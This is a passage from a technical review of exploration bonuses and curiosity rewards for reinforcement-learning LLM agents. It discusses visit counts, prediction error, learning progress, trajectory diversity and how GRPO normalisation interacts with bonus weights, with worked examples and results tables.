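These totals reflect the bonus, the tips and the mixed updates together. The appendix reports one test that isolates the bonus, on a ScienceWorld task where the agent must mix two paints to get a third colour. Without the bonus, learning levelled off at a lower score. Halving the bonus made learning slower but smoother, and doubling it made learning somewhat unstable. Both versions still ended at about the same score as the original, as did a version that replaced $1/n$ with random network distillation,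 an intrinsic reward based on prediction error.

On this task, adding a bonus helped, but the choice of bonus didn't matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bonus keeps the agent's behaviour from becoming uniform, and they show that the entropy of its policy (the spread of its choices) stays higher with the bonus than without it. If this explains the benefit, counting states correctly may matter little, and a simpler way of keeping the policy varied might work as well, though they did not test one.

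Another experiment on the same task suggests that the bonus is not enough without the tips. When the agent used tips in only a tenth of rounds instead of a quarter, performance dropped sharply, and the researchers say the method effectively collapsed to GRPO. The bonus appears to have still been on in that experiment, and if so, it did little with so few tips. In two other tests, on tasks where EMPO² had done especially well, removing either kind of update with tips also made the results worse.

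Writing, storing and looking up the tips took about 19% of the time spent generating attempts in the rounds that used them. When Liu and colleagues plotted scores against total training time on the light-bulb type of task, EMPO² still scored far higher than GRPO.

### Ten steps in a loop

The penalty and the bonus treat a looping agent quite differently. In this example, an agent takes ten steps, and every step returns the same observation, which is new to the agent at the first step. The example includes the classical bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for comparison, with $\beta = 1$, and the $1/n$ bonus is read as applying to every visit.

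| Visit | Penalty of 1/40 | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.025 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −0.025 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 4 | −0.025 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.025 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 6 | −0.025 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 7 | −0.025 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 8 | −0.025 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 9 | −0.025 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.025 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Total | −0.225 | 2.93 | 5.02 |

Ten different observations would have incurred no penalty and received a total of 10 under either bonus. All three schemes therefore favour exploring over looping, but the loop still receives about half that total under the square root and less than a third of it under $1/n$. If EMPO² rewards only the first visit, the loop receives 1.

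A loop between two places earns more because the early visits to each place earn the most. If the agent walks back and forth between the fridge and the microwave, seeing each five times, the total is 4.57 under $1/n$ and 6.46 under $1/\sqrt{n}$. Under the penalty, the agent gets two observations without penalty instead of one and is penalised 0.2 for the other eight.

The gap widens as the loop goes on. After 50 visits to a single state, the agent has earned 4.5 under $1/n$ and 12.8 under the square root, and has lost 1.2 under the penalty. The difference matters most when the agent could complete the task instead. If the mug is already cold and the coffee machine is in front of the agent, completing the task ends all further bonuses. The agent therefore earns a little more for each step it delays under either bonus, but gains nothing by waiting under the penalty.

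These figures assume that the program recognizes repeats. If the agent reloads a shop page whose clock has changed each time, exact matching counts ten new observations and the penalty is zero. With a similarity threshold that ignores the clock, the program would count one state and the bonus would still total 2.93. Under exact matching, the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from reloading such a page, whereas a bonus encourages it.

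## Rewarding surprise and variety across whole trajectories

Most of the bonuses and penalties described so far need a rule for telling a new state from an old one, but prediction-error curiosity does not. A second model, called a world model, predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent's intrinsic reward grows with the prediction error. A model usually predicts familiar things well, so a large error suggests that the agent has reached something unfamiliar.

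Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the current observation and chooses an action.
2. The world model receives the same observation and the action, and predicts the next observation, $\hat{o}$.
3. The environment returns the actual next observation, $o$. The agent receives the distance between the two, $\lVert \hat{o} - o \rVert$, as a reward.
4. The world model trains on what happened, so its error on a similar step will be smaller next time.

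The last operation makes the reward fade with experience, as it does under a visit count. The reward also fades for states the agent has never visited. Once the world model has learned that clicking "Kitchen" in the online shop brings up a grid of products, it will predict much the same for "Garden", so the first visit there will earn little reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this form of reward to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

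### A desktop explorer with nine rewards

*ScreenExplorer* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used prediction error to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) with 3 billion parameters, on a real Linux desktop with a web browser. The agent had no task. At each step it received a screenshot and a prompt asking it to explore as much as possible, and it wrote an intention and an action, such as a click at given coordinates. Each episode lasted ten steps.

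The reward had nine terms. Three of the rows below each cover two terms, one for the image of the screen and one for its text. Dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 for a valid action, 0 for an invalid one |
| Instantaneous change (two terms) | Dissimilarity between the screens just before and just after the action |
| Subsequent change (two terms) | Average dissimilarity between the screens from earlier steps and those from later steps |
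| World-model curiosity (two terms) | Dissimilarity between the predicted screen and the actual one |
| Environment description | Similarity between the stated intention and the text on the screen |
| Intent interpretation | Similarity between the stated intention and the text at the spot the agent clicked |

The total is the format reward multiplied by the sum of the other eight, so an invalid action earns nothing.

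The world model started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. It took in the screenshot, the action and an embedding of the on-screen text, and predicted the next screenshot and embedding. In each round, the agent explored eight desktops in parallel for ten steps each. The world model then trained on those 80 steps, and GRPO updated the agent, treating all 80 as one group.

Niu and colleagues measured the result by running 20 new episodes per model and averaging the dissimilarity between pairs of screens, both within each episode and across all 200 screens. The figures below are for a sampling temperature of 1.0. UI-TARS is a commercial model for operating computers.

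| Model | Valid actions | Within episodes, image | Within episodes, text | Across episodes, image | Across episodes, text | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 62% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| After distillation | 93% | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 96% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
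| UI-TARS 1.5 | 82% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Reinforcement learning raised the small model's average diversity from 0.21 to 0.51, above that of a model 24 times its size. The larger models still showed slightly more visual variety across episodes, so the trained agent's advantage came mainly from greater variety within each episode.

For distillation, the researchers selected good single steps from the training episodes and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. This raised the average to 0.53. A second version, which used only 199 automatically selected steps, reached 0.55. If 199 examples are enough, the original model probably needed to learn to write valid actions and hit the intended icon more than it needed a search strategy. The rise in valid actions from 62% to 99% also supports this interpretation.

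These scores measure nearly the same thing as the reward, since both depend on how different the screens look. They show that the agent learned to do what the reward encouraged, but not that it learned anything useful for a task.

### What the world model contributed

When Niu and colleagues repeated the training without the world-model terms, the agent struggled even to learn the action format, and its exploration stagnated early. An agent whose only exploration reward came from the world model got past this early stage, but it ended up exploring less well than the agent trained with all the terms.

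According to the researchers, prediction error increased the variance of the advantages, which gave GRPO a clearer direction. This can't be literally right, because their formula divides by the standard deviation, which fixes the variance at 1. The advantages could still have had a wider range, with a few steps standing out more. Another possibility is that rewarding prediction error taught the agent the format, without drawing it to anything unfamiliar. The untrained agent clicked almost at random, so most of its clicks changed nothing and earned little from a reward for change. But a fresh world model mispredicts nearly everything, so any valid action would have earned something for prediction error.

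Removing other terms had milder effects. Without the reward for instantaneous change, the agent learned to open the browser but often got stuck repeating actions that did nothing. Without any of the image-based terms, it still explored effectively using only changes in the text, which is encouraging for web agents that read pages as text.

### Why the agents kept opening the news

Some agents got stuck on content that was always new but irrelevant. Niu and colleagues give the examples of clicking the first news item and opening video sites, but they do not report how often this happened.

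This is an instance of the noisy-TV problem, named after a curious agent that finds a television showing random static. The world model can never learn to predict the next frame, so its error stays high and the agent keeps earning reward for watching, though it learns nothing about the rest of the house. A video site has the same effect on a desktop agent, and so does a news page, though more slowly, because its headlines keep changing.

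In ScreenExplorer, the rewards for change contributed to the problem along with prediction error. A playing video changes the screen between steps, so the agent also earns those rewards by watching it. The problem was worse because the agent received only the current screenshot and a fixed prompt. Like the shop agent without a memory, it could not tell that it had already read three news stories.

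The world model's error fell slightly at first, then stayed high for the rest of training. Niu and colleagues interpret this as sustained curiosity, but an agent that kept visiting unpredictable pages would produce the same curve.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the noisy-television effect in a maze of four rooms, one of which contained a number that changed randomly at every step. An agent trained with random network distillation, which rewards the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network, spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent trained by a goal-conditioned method. It also reached 91% of the possible states, against 36% for the other agent, but only because each value of the random number counted as a separate state. A measure of coverage or diversity can therefore rise when an agent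 is stuck observing random noise.

### Rewarding improvement instead of error

The usual proposed fix is to reward the agent for learning progress, which means its world model getting better at predicting, rather than for predicting badly. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) goes further and reserves the word "curious" for agents that choose actions by how much improvement they expect.

Suppose the shop has a "Kitchen" button that always opens the same page, and a banner that shows one of two adverts at random. The world model's error on the button starts at 1 and halves with each visit. Its best prediction for the banner is halfway between the two adverts, which is always wrong by 1. Over ten visits to each, a prediction-error bonus totals about 2 for the button and 10 for the banner, while a learning-progress bonus totals about 1 for the button and 0 for the banner.

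The improvement is hard to measure. Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991, in the version that Bhaskara and Wang describe, trains the world model on a step and compares its error on that step before and after. But training on an example nearly always reduces the error on that example. If each update to a simple model moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards what appeared, the reward is a tenth of the prediction error, whether the model has learned a rule or merely shifted towards the latest advert.

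Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by testing the world model on an observation it has not yet trained on. They also train a second network, the error model, to estimate how large an error the previous version of the world model would have made after the same observation and action. Let $\varepsilon$ be the logarithm of the current version's squared error, and $g$ the error model's estimate of the same quantity for the previous version. The reward is

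$$r^{\mathrm{int}} = g - \varepsilon$$

Halving the squared error gives a reward of about 0.69 (with natural logarithms), whatever the initial error. For pure noise, the two versions are equally wrong on average, so individual rewards vary but average zero.

Hou and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall displayed random pixels. In another, the agent could trigger the noise itself, because standing idle replaced its view with a random photograph. Their agent visited the most places in both noisy versions (1,434 and 1,340), but a method that rewards distance from earlier states did slightly better in the version without noise.

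The same trade-off was larger in a simple driving task. Without noise, the learning-progress agent covered 76.5% of the possible states, well below the 91.2% covered by an agent that rewarded disagreement among several world models. With noise, the learning-progress agent covered 67.0% and the disagreement agent 61.0%. Adding noise reduced one prediction-error method's coverage from 90.9% to 12.8%. Rewarding learning progress therefore helps protect exploration against noise, but it can reduce exploration when there is no noise.

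Bhaskara and Wang estimate the unlearnable part of the error directly. Their second network, the critic, predicts how much error will remain for a given state and action once the world model has finished learning. The agent's reward is the current error minus that estimate, which for the banner is 1 − 1 = 0. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict. In a small grid world with both learnable and random areas, the world model learned faster and became more accurate with this reward than with prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation.

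None of these tests involved a language model, and the noise in them was designed to be useless. On a website, unpredictable content is often the information the agent needs. A world model cannot learn to predict the price of a kettle the agent has never looked at, so a reward that excludes whatever the model cannot learn to predict would also exclude much of the value of opening product pages.

### Where prediction error did better

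*WorldLLM* compared the two rewards in a text environment, and prediction error won. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, used a game in which a player can water a seed to grow a plant, feed a plant to a small herbivore, and feed two plants to a large one. Their system had three parts. One language model predicted what each action would do, with a list of written hypotheses about the game in its prompt. Another language model revised the hypotheses. A small neural network, not a language model, played the game to collect evidence, and it learned from one of three curiosity rewards:

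- Prediction error paid more for an outcome that the language model had considered improbable.
- Plain learning progress paid for any change in that probability, up or down, after the hypotheses changed.
- Grouped learning progress averaged such changes over six types of event, which the researchers had defined by hand.

The scores below measure how well the language model predicted test events over the course of training. A score of 1 means it predicted perfectly throughout, and 0 means it predicted no better than it did without hypotheses.

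| How the player chose actions | Moving | Picking up one object | Picking up two | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Prediction error | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Plain learning progress | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Grouped learning progress | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

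Plain learning progress did worse than random play on everything except moving. The player collected mostly examples of walking around, so the hypotheses explained little else. Levy and colleagues say that estimates of progress on single events tend to be noisy, and grouping the events clearly helped. The player also received as much reward when a prediction got worse as when it got better. This may have mattered because a reworded hypothesis can shift the language model's probabilities for many kinds of events.

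The game also suited prediction error as a reward. Its more advanced events take more words to describe and are harder for a language model to predict, so the reward happened to rise with difficulty and led the player through the game in a sensible order. Levy and colleagues do not expect this in more complex environments. On a news site, the pattern would probably reverse, since the least predictable text is only one click away.

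Higher probabilities did not always produce correct predictions either. Given hypotheses from the prediction-error player, the model included the correct outcome for growing a small herbivore in its top three guesses only 2% of the time.

### Using the agent's own predictions

Both systems kept the world model separate from the agent. In GLANCE, from *What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the agent makes the prediction itself. It is a vision-language model trained to write down what it expects to see before each action. A small network, the projector, converts the model's internal representation of that prediction into the form an image encoder produces. The agent is rewarded for the distance between the converted prediction and the encoded next image.

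Li and colleagues added this reward to existing training methods for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tested it on two grid puzzles, indoor navigation, a robot arm and a drawing task. When the environment rewarded only success and correct format, the average score rose from 0.76 to 0.80, and success in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 61% to 74%. With a weaker training method, success rose from 25% to 66% with the robot arm but fell from 81% to 79% in navigation.

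They encountered the opposite of the noisy-TV problem, which they call curiosity drain. The projector quickly found a superficial way to match predictions to images, so the error vanished and the agent stopped exploring long before it knew the environment. To fix this, they reset the projector to random values whenever the error stopped changing. The error then jumped, familiar states became surprising again, and in their training curves the success rate tended to rise after each jump.

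A reset is a deliberate exception to Tian and colleagues' rule that a novelty signal should never count a visited state as new again. In a puzzle, the agent repeats some exploration as a result. On a desktop with a browser, each reset might also send the agent back to news sites.

### Scoring the variety of a whole attempt

A developer can also score an entire trajectory, as Ye and colleagues did with checkpoint coverage. Without a prepared list, the simplest score is the average dissimilarity between the trajectory's states, which Niu and colleagues used for evaluation. For $T$ states,

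$$d = \frac{2}{T(T-1)} \sum_{k<l} \big[1 - \mathrm{sim}(o_k, o_l)\big]$$

(Their printed formula leaves out the 2, but their scores are too high for that version.)

This average can score a repetitive agent above one that explores more. Suppose an agent spends ten steps switching between two screens that have nothing in common. Of the 45 pairs of observations, 25 are completely different, so the score is 0.56. Another agent opens ten different pages of one shop, each with a dissimilarity of 0.4 to every other, and scores only 0.40 despite finding five times as many pages. A count of distinct observations would correctly rank the second agent higher.

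Another kind of score compares an attempt with earlier attempts at the same problem. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, store an embedding $z'$ of each earlier answer in a memory $\Phi$ and give a new answer with embedding $z$ the bonus

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \Big(1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi} \cos(z, z')\Big)$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns no reward, however novel it is. The second factor is large when the new answer is quite different from even the most similar earlier answer.

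Restricting the bonus to successes makes it much safer, but the model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Hu and colleagues handle such groups separately, by restarting from a promising point in a failed answer. *RetroAgent* (2026) offers a compromise for agents: it scores each attempt by how far it got and adds a bonus only if the score beats the best group result so far on the same task. A failed attempt can earn this bonus, but not by repeating the same partial progress.

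### What one score for the whole attempt hides

Under GRPO, scoring a whole trajectory gives every action in it the same advantage. If an agent opens five new cupboards and wastes the other 45 steps at the sink, its trajectory may still be the most varied in its group, and training then makes all 50 actions more likely. Training on many trajectories should correct this, because wasted steps also occur in low-scoring ones, but it takes far more trajectories than penalizing the wasted steps directly.

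ScreenExplorer's reward for subsequent change is meant to divide credit for a trajectory's variety among its steps. In the example below, an agent takes five actions on the desktop, and the third opens a browser that looks nothing like the desktop.

| Action | Screen afterwards | Instantaneous change | Subsequent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desktop | 0 | no earlier screens |
| 2 | Desktop | 0 | 1.00 |
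| 3 | Browser | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Browser | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Browser | 0 | no later screens |

The second action did nothing, but it earns as much for subsequent change as the action that opened the browser, because every screen before it differs from every screen after it. The subsequent-change reward therefore identifies roughly the right part of the episode but not the right step. The instantaneous-change term identifies the step, which may be one reason the agent did worse without that term.

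Rewarding steps separately has the reverse problem. ScreenExplorer calculates each action's advantage from that action's own reward, ignoring later rewards. Filling in a field of a registration form barely changes the screen, so it earns little, even if the form leads to an entire application. The subsequent-change term is the only part of the reward that credits such a step for what comes later. PPO's value function accounts for later rewards more directly.

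### Tests on single answers

Most of the evidence for trajectory scores comes from models that answer a mathematics problem in a single response. On six sets of such problems, Hu and colleagues raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 47.1% with plain GRPO to 52.0%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. Without the restarts, the novelty bonus produced about 4 points of each gain.

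*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also rewards only correct answers, but measures novelty by how improbable an answer's 100 most surprising tokens are under a frozen copy of the model. Freezing the copy keeps the measure fixed as the model trains. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, use no bonus, which they say needs careful tuning. They reward an answer for improving the best result in a group, so variety is rewarded only when it improves that result.

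These results apply only loosely to agents, which need new observations, not just new wording. Even for reasoning, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such scores capture meaningful novelty.

### Tests on agents

In ALFWorld, *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) rewards an agent for visiting different places in different attempts. When the task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, an agent trained with GiGPO took the same route in seven of eight attempts. The agent trained with the diversity reward used three successful routes, one of them more direct. Raising the reward's weight from 0 to 0.5 increased the average difference between attempts from 0.086 to 0.136, while task performance stayed competitive. The added variety did not come from wandering, but its benefit for success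 seems small.

The difference between variety and activity is clearer in tool use. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a model to assign parts of a problem to different tools. Without a diversity reward, the number of different tools per attempt dropped quickly and accuracy levelled off early. Both stayed higher with the reward. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images, giving it a bonus for successful attempts that used any tool. The share of attempts with a tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy improved only modestly.

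There is good evidence that coding agents repeat themselves across attempts, but little on whether a bonus would help. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) notes that few studies have tried rewards from a model's own feedback on agents that work through whole software projects. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model GLM-5.1 make five independent attempts at each of 300 software issues. One attempt per issue solved 58 issues on average and five solved 88, and each extra attempt added less than the one before. Failed attempts at the same issue mostly changed the same files, with an average Jaccard index of 0.84.

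Rewarding a coding agent for editing files that earlier attempts left alone could drive it away from the bug, which may well be in the file that every attempt edits. *SWE-Trail* instead used earlier attempts to find moments where a new attempt was likely to follow the same course. In one case, every failed attempt had made an edit and then gone on reading without running the tests. When a new attempt reached such a moment, the agent proposed several next actions, the system briefly tried two of them, and the agent continued from the more promising one. *SWE-Replay* (2026) similarly reuses stored attempts when an agent is solving problems rather than training, by restarting from steps that might lead to unexplored parts of the code.

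A student model that imitated the SWE-Trail attempts solved 2.3 percentage points more issues on one benchmark, and 1.6 points more on another, than a student that imitated independent attempts. The same procedure without the stored attempts gained only 0.1 and 0.7 points. Putting lessons from earlier attempts into the agent's prompt lowered the second benchmark's score by 2.8 points, presumably because the student learned to rely on advice it lacked during the test. EMPO² removes its tips from some of its updates to avoid this dependence.

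## Setting the size, sign and timing of the bonus

After finding a way to measure novelty, a developer must decide how much it should count against success at the task. A bonus that is too small has no effect, while one that is too large gives the agent more reward for exploring than for finishing. It also matters whether the developer rewards new observations or penalizes repeats, because the two schemes push the length of an episode in opposite directions.

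### Why a bonus and a penalty are not mirror images

Suppose one scheme pays $\gamma$ for every step that brings a new observation, and another charges $\gamma$ for every step that brings a repeat. Write $\mathbb{1}[\text{new}]$ for 1 if the observation is new and 0 if it is not. The penalty on a step is then

$$-\gamma\,(1 - \mathbb{1}[\text{new}]) = \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[\text{new}] - \gamma$$

which is the bonus minus $\gamma$. Paying for new observations is therefore the same as charging for repeats and adding a constant $\gamma$ for every step the agent takes. If all episodes had the same length, the constant would add up to the same amount in each and make no difference to training. But an agent can change the length of an episode, most obviously by succeeding.

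If $\gamma$ is one-fortieth of the reward for success and there is no discounting, an agent that succeeds after 12 steps, all with new observations, earns 1 + 12/40 = 1.30 under the bonus. One that succeeds after 48 such steps earns 2.20. Under the penalty, both earn 1.00. If these two attempts formed a GRPO group, the quicker success would get a negative advantage under the bonus, and training would make the shorter route less likely.

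A failed episode can earn more than a successful one. A failure with fifty new observations earns 1.25, while a success in eight steps, the length of the successful mug episode, earns at most 1.20.

Discounting can reverse the order. If every step of delay cuts a reward by 5%, the total is 0.80 for the 12-step success and 0.55 for the 48-step success. However, the reward for succeeding at step 48 contributes only 0.09 of that 0.55, so the agent has little incentive to learn long tasks.

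The penalty has the opposite problem, because an agent can avoid repeats by stopping. Suppose an agent can end the episode itself, as in WebShop, and expects 20 more repeats if it continues, for a total penalty of 0.5. Continuing is then worthwhile only if it raises the agent's chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) shows how much pushing a model towards short attempts can reduce its accuracy, although it used a penalty on length rather than repetition. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems for a reward of 1 if correct, minus up to 0.3 depending on the length of the answer. After 40 training steps, its accuracy had fallen from about 71.5% to 8%, averaged over four runs. When every attempt at a problem failed, the shortest one scored best, and the model ended up writing only a few tokens.

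In a single run that favoured long wrong answers instead, accuracy held at 73.6%. Yu suggests that cutting an answer short destroys it but padding does not. Padding can do more harm to an agent with a step limit, which can run out of steps before finishing.

### Choosing the weight

Dupty and colleagues tried three sizes for their duplicate-observation penalty. If every step after the first in a 50-step episode produces a duplicate observation, the agent receives the penalty 49 times. The table gives the total penalty in that case as a multiple of the reward for success.

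| Penalty per repeat | Cost of 49 repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 4.90 | Training became unstable |
| 1/40 | 1.23 | Clear, consistent improvement |
| 1/100 | 0.49 | No better than without the penalty |

With a penalty of 1/10 per repeat, an agent that succeeds after eleven repeats gets less total reward than one that fails without repeating anything. At 1/40 this takes more than 40 repeats, and at 1/100 it cannot happen within 50 steps. A developer can rule it out by keeping the penalty below one divided by the step limit. This rule is cautious, since the value that worked, 1/40, is slightly above that threshold.

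Typical episodes matter more than the worst case. After 25 training steps, the agent trained without the penalty averaged 47 steps per episode, about 70% of which involved a repeat. With roughly 33 repeats per episode, the penalty would total 3.3, 0.8 or 0.3 at the three weights, while a success rate of 11% gives an average task reward of only 0.11. At the heaviest weight, nearly all of the early learning signal was about repetition, which may be why training became unstable.

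With the middle weight, the penalty also outweighed the task reward at that stage. But the penalty shrinks as the agent stops looping. The fully trained agent made only one or two repeats per episode, for a penalty of a few hundredths, so the task reward outweighed the penalty without any change to the weight.

A weight chosen for one environment may not suit another. WebShop episodes last at most 15 steps, so the same weight of 1/40 can subtract at most about 0.38 from an episode's total reward there. Dupty and colleagues also tested only three weights and reported no success rates for the two they rejected.

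Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their novelty bonus for mathematics. Average accuracy was 48.0% with a bonus weight of 0, 48.2% with 0.5, 52.0% with 1 and 41.6% with 5. But in EMPO², halving or doubling the bonus hardly changed the final score. This may be because EMPO² puts its bonus through GRPO's group scoring, which can cancel the weight, while the other two methods do not.

### How group scoring cancels the weight

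Suppose eight attempts at a task all fail and earn novelty bonuses of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.08. The average is 0.045 and the standard deviation is about 0.023. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. If the developer makes every bonus a thousand times smaller, the advantages stay the same. For bonuses $b_i$ with average $\bar b$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$, multiplying everything by a weight $c$ gives

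$$\frac{c\,b_i - c\,\bar b}{c\,\sigma_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\sigma_b}$$

The weight makes a difference only if it is zero or negligible compared with the tiny constant that software adds to the denominator.

The bonus affects the advantages most when all attempts get the same task reward. If only the attempt with the largest bonus completes the task, its total is 1.08 and its advantage is +2.64. The seven failures then get advantages between −0.46 and −0.29, so novelty hardly separates them.

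That is partly its purpose, but the developer can no longer choose how strongly such groups count, and they may be the majority early in training. Trivial differences also count in full. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the unavoidable noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards within a group.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on ALFWorld agents. The extra reward was for predicting the next observation correctly, the opposite of curiosity, and each step earned a weight times the change in prediction accuracy since the step before. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, against a success reward of 10, all produced advantages of up to about 7 to 9. (They exceed 1.53 because the software pooled individual steps, up to 200 in a group, instead of whole attempts.)

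All three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. The agents had settled into situations that they could predict perfectly, where they never completed a task.

Wang then varied how training used the reward. The figures below are for a model with 4 billion parameters and are averaged over the last six checks during training. Most come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

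| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no extra reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| GRPO with a random reward of the same variance | 23.4% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No extra reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, scaled separately and capped | 31.2% |
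| Prediction reward, faded out early | 40.1% |
| PPO with the prediction reward | 37.5% |

A novelty bonus would not drive an agent towards predictable places, so it may not cause the same total collapse. The random reward is a closer comparison, and it halved the success rate even though the agent could not influence it. A bonus given whenever a web page shows a different advertisement would add much the same kind of noise.

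### Keeping the bonus out of the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's average and skip the division. The eight failures then get advantages between −0.035 and +0.035, while a lone success among failures gets about +0.9. In the ALFWorld test this prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward added nothing useful. In Yu's length experiment it kept accuracy at 71.8% in a single run.

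*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that skipping the division improved results when the reward was noisy and differed for nearly every attempt, as an embedding-based novelty score does. Skipping it made little difference with sparse, exact rewards. Without the division, the weight matters again, so the developer has to tune it, and a small weight leaves failed groups with very little influence.

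Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed also prevents the inflation, but it discards the attempts that the bonus was supposed to make useful. It is also easy to implement incorrectly, because some training software identifies these groups by their identical rewards, and the rewards are no longer identical once each attempt has its own bonus. Yu ran a standard trainer twice, changing only whether this filter used the total score or correctness. Final accuracy was 16.0% with the total score and 76.3% with correctness.

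Hu and colleagues keep the division for the task reward and add novelty afterwards:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{final}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + w\, b_i$$

where $r_i$ is the task reward, $b_i$ the novelty bonus and $w$ its weight. If every reward in the group is the same, the first term is zero. The weight now has a fixed meaning: it is the extra advantage for a completely novel attempt.

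For example, in a group of eight successes with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.08, adding the bonus before the division gives the four least novel successes negative advantages, so training discourages correct work. Adding it after the division gives all eight a small positive advantage. But the bonus can then only encourage, because it isn't compared with the group's average. If failures received it too, each would become somewhat more likely, which is a good reason to give the bonus only to successes.

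### Paying only for success, and capping the bonus

If only successful attempts can earn the bonus, the agent no longer gains reward by wandering without reaching the goal. But, as with no bonus, it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Such a bonus can help an agent find another route to a goal it has already reached, but can't help it reach the goal for the first time.

The bonus can also reduce performance on the training tasks. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* measures each correct attempt's novelty against the other correct attempts at the same problem, in standard deviations, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and multiplies it by 0.1. A success therefore gains or loses at most 0.2. Accuracy on Bridges, one of the four training puzzles, was 46.0% with the bonus and 79.5% without it. On Pattern, another of the four, it was 66.7% with the bonus and 53.5% without.

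Although the model had not trained on mathematics, the share of hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 29% to 36%. The researchers think the bonus preserved the model's tendency to try and abandon ideas, but made it somewhat worse at carrying out a single idea. Group scoring may also have contributed to the loss on Bridges. When every attempt in a group succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight of 0.1, so unusual solutions gain a large advantage over ordinary ones.

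A cap limits the bonus relative to the task reward. Dai and colleagues use the total

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $B$ the bonus, $\alpha$ its scale, $\kappa$ the setting for the cap and $\omega_t$ a weight that can change during training. With $r = -1$ for a failure, $\kappa = 3$ and $\omega_t = 1$, novelty can raise the total to −0.67 at most, so a failure can never look like a success. If a failure earns 0, however, the cap is also 0, and the formula pays only for success.

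A cap doesn't stop GRPO from inflating reward differences within a failed group. Totals there can still vary between −1 and −0.67, and GRPO rescales them to the same spread as in any other group. In the ALFWorld test, the capped version avoided the collapse but still did much worse than training with no extra reward.

### Changing the bonus over time

Exploration is most useful early, so developers often reduce the bonus as training goes on. Dai and colleagues compared several schedules on mathematics problems, using a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability. In their experiment, the bonus helped only when it was reduced during training. GRPO averaged 48.2% both without the bonus and with a constant one. The average rose to 48.7% with a linear fade, 49.7% with a cosine fade, and 50.6% with a staircase schedule that kept the bonus high and then removed it abruptly.

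They suggest that the gentler schedules weakened exploration too soon. The cancellation may be another reason to prefer an abrupt end, since reducing a weight has no effect in a group where the weight cancels. Wang saw this with the prediction reward. In a run that slowly faded the weight from 0.1 to zero, performance began to decline while the weight was still about 0.068, and it did not recover during about 30 final steps with almost no extra reward. A faster fade, completed before the decline began, avoided the collapse.

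Fading out the bonus therefore requires a well-chosen end point, which is hard to know in advance. After that point, the bonus no longer helps the agent with tasks it has not yet solved.

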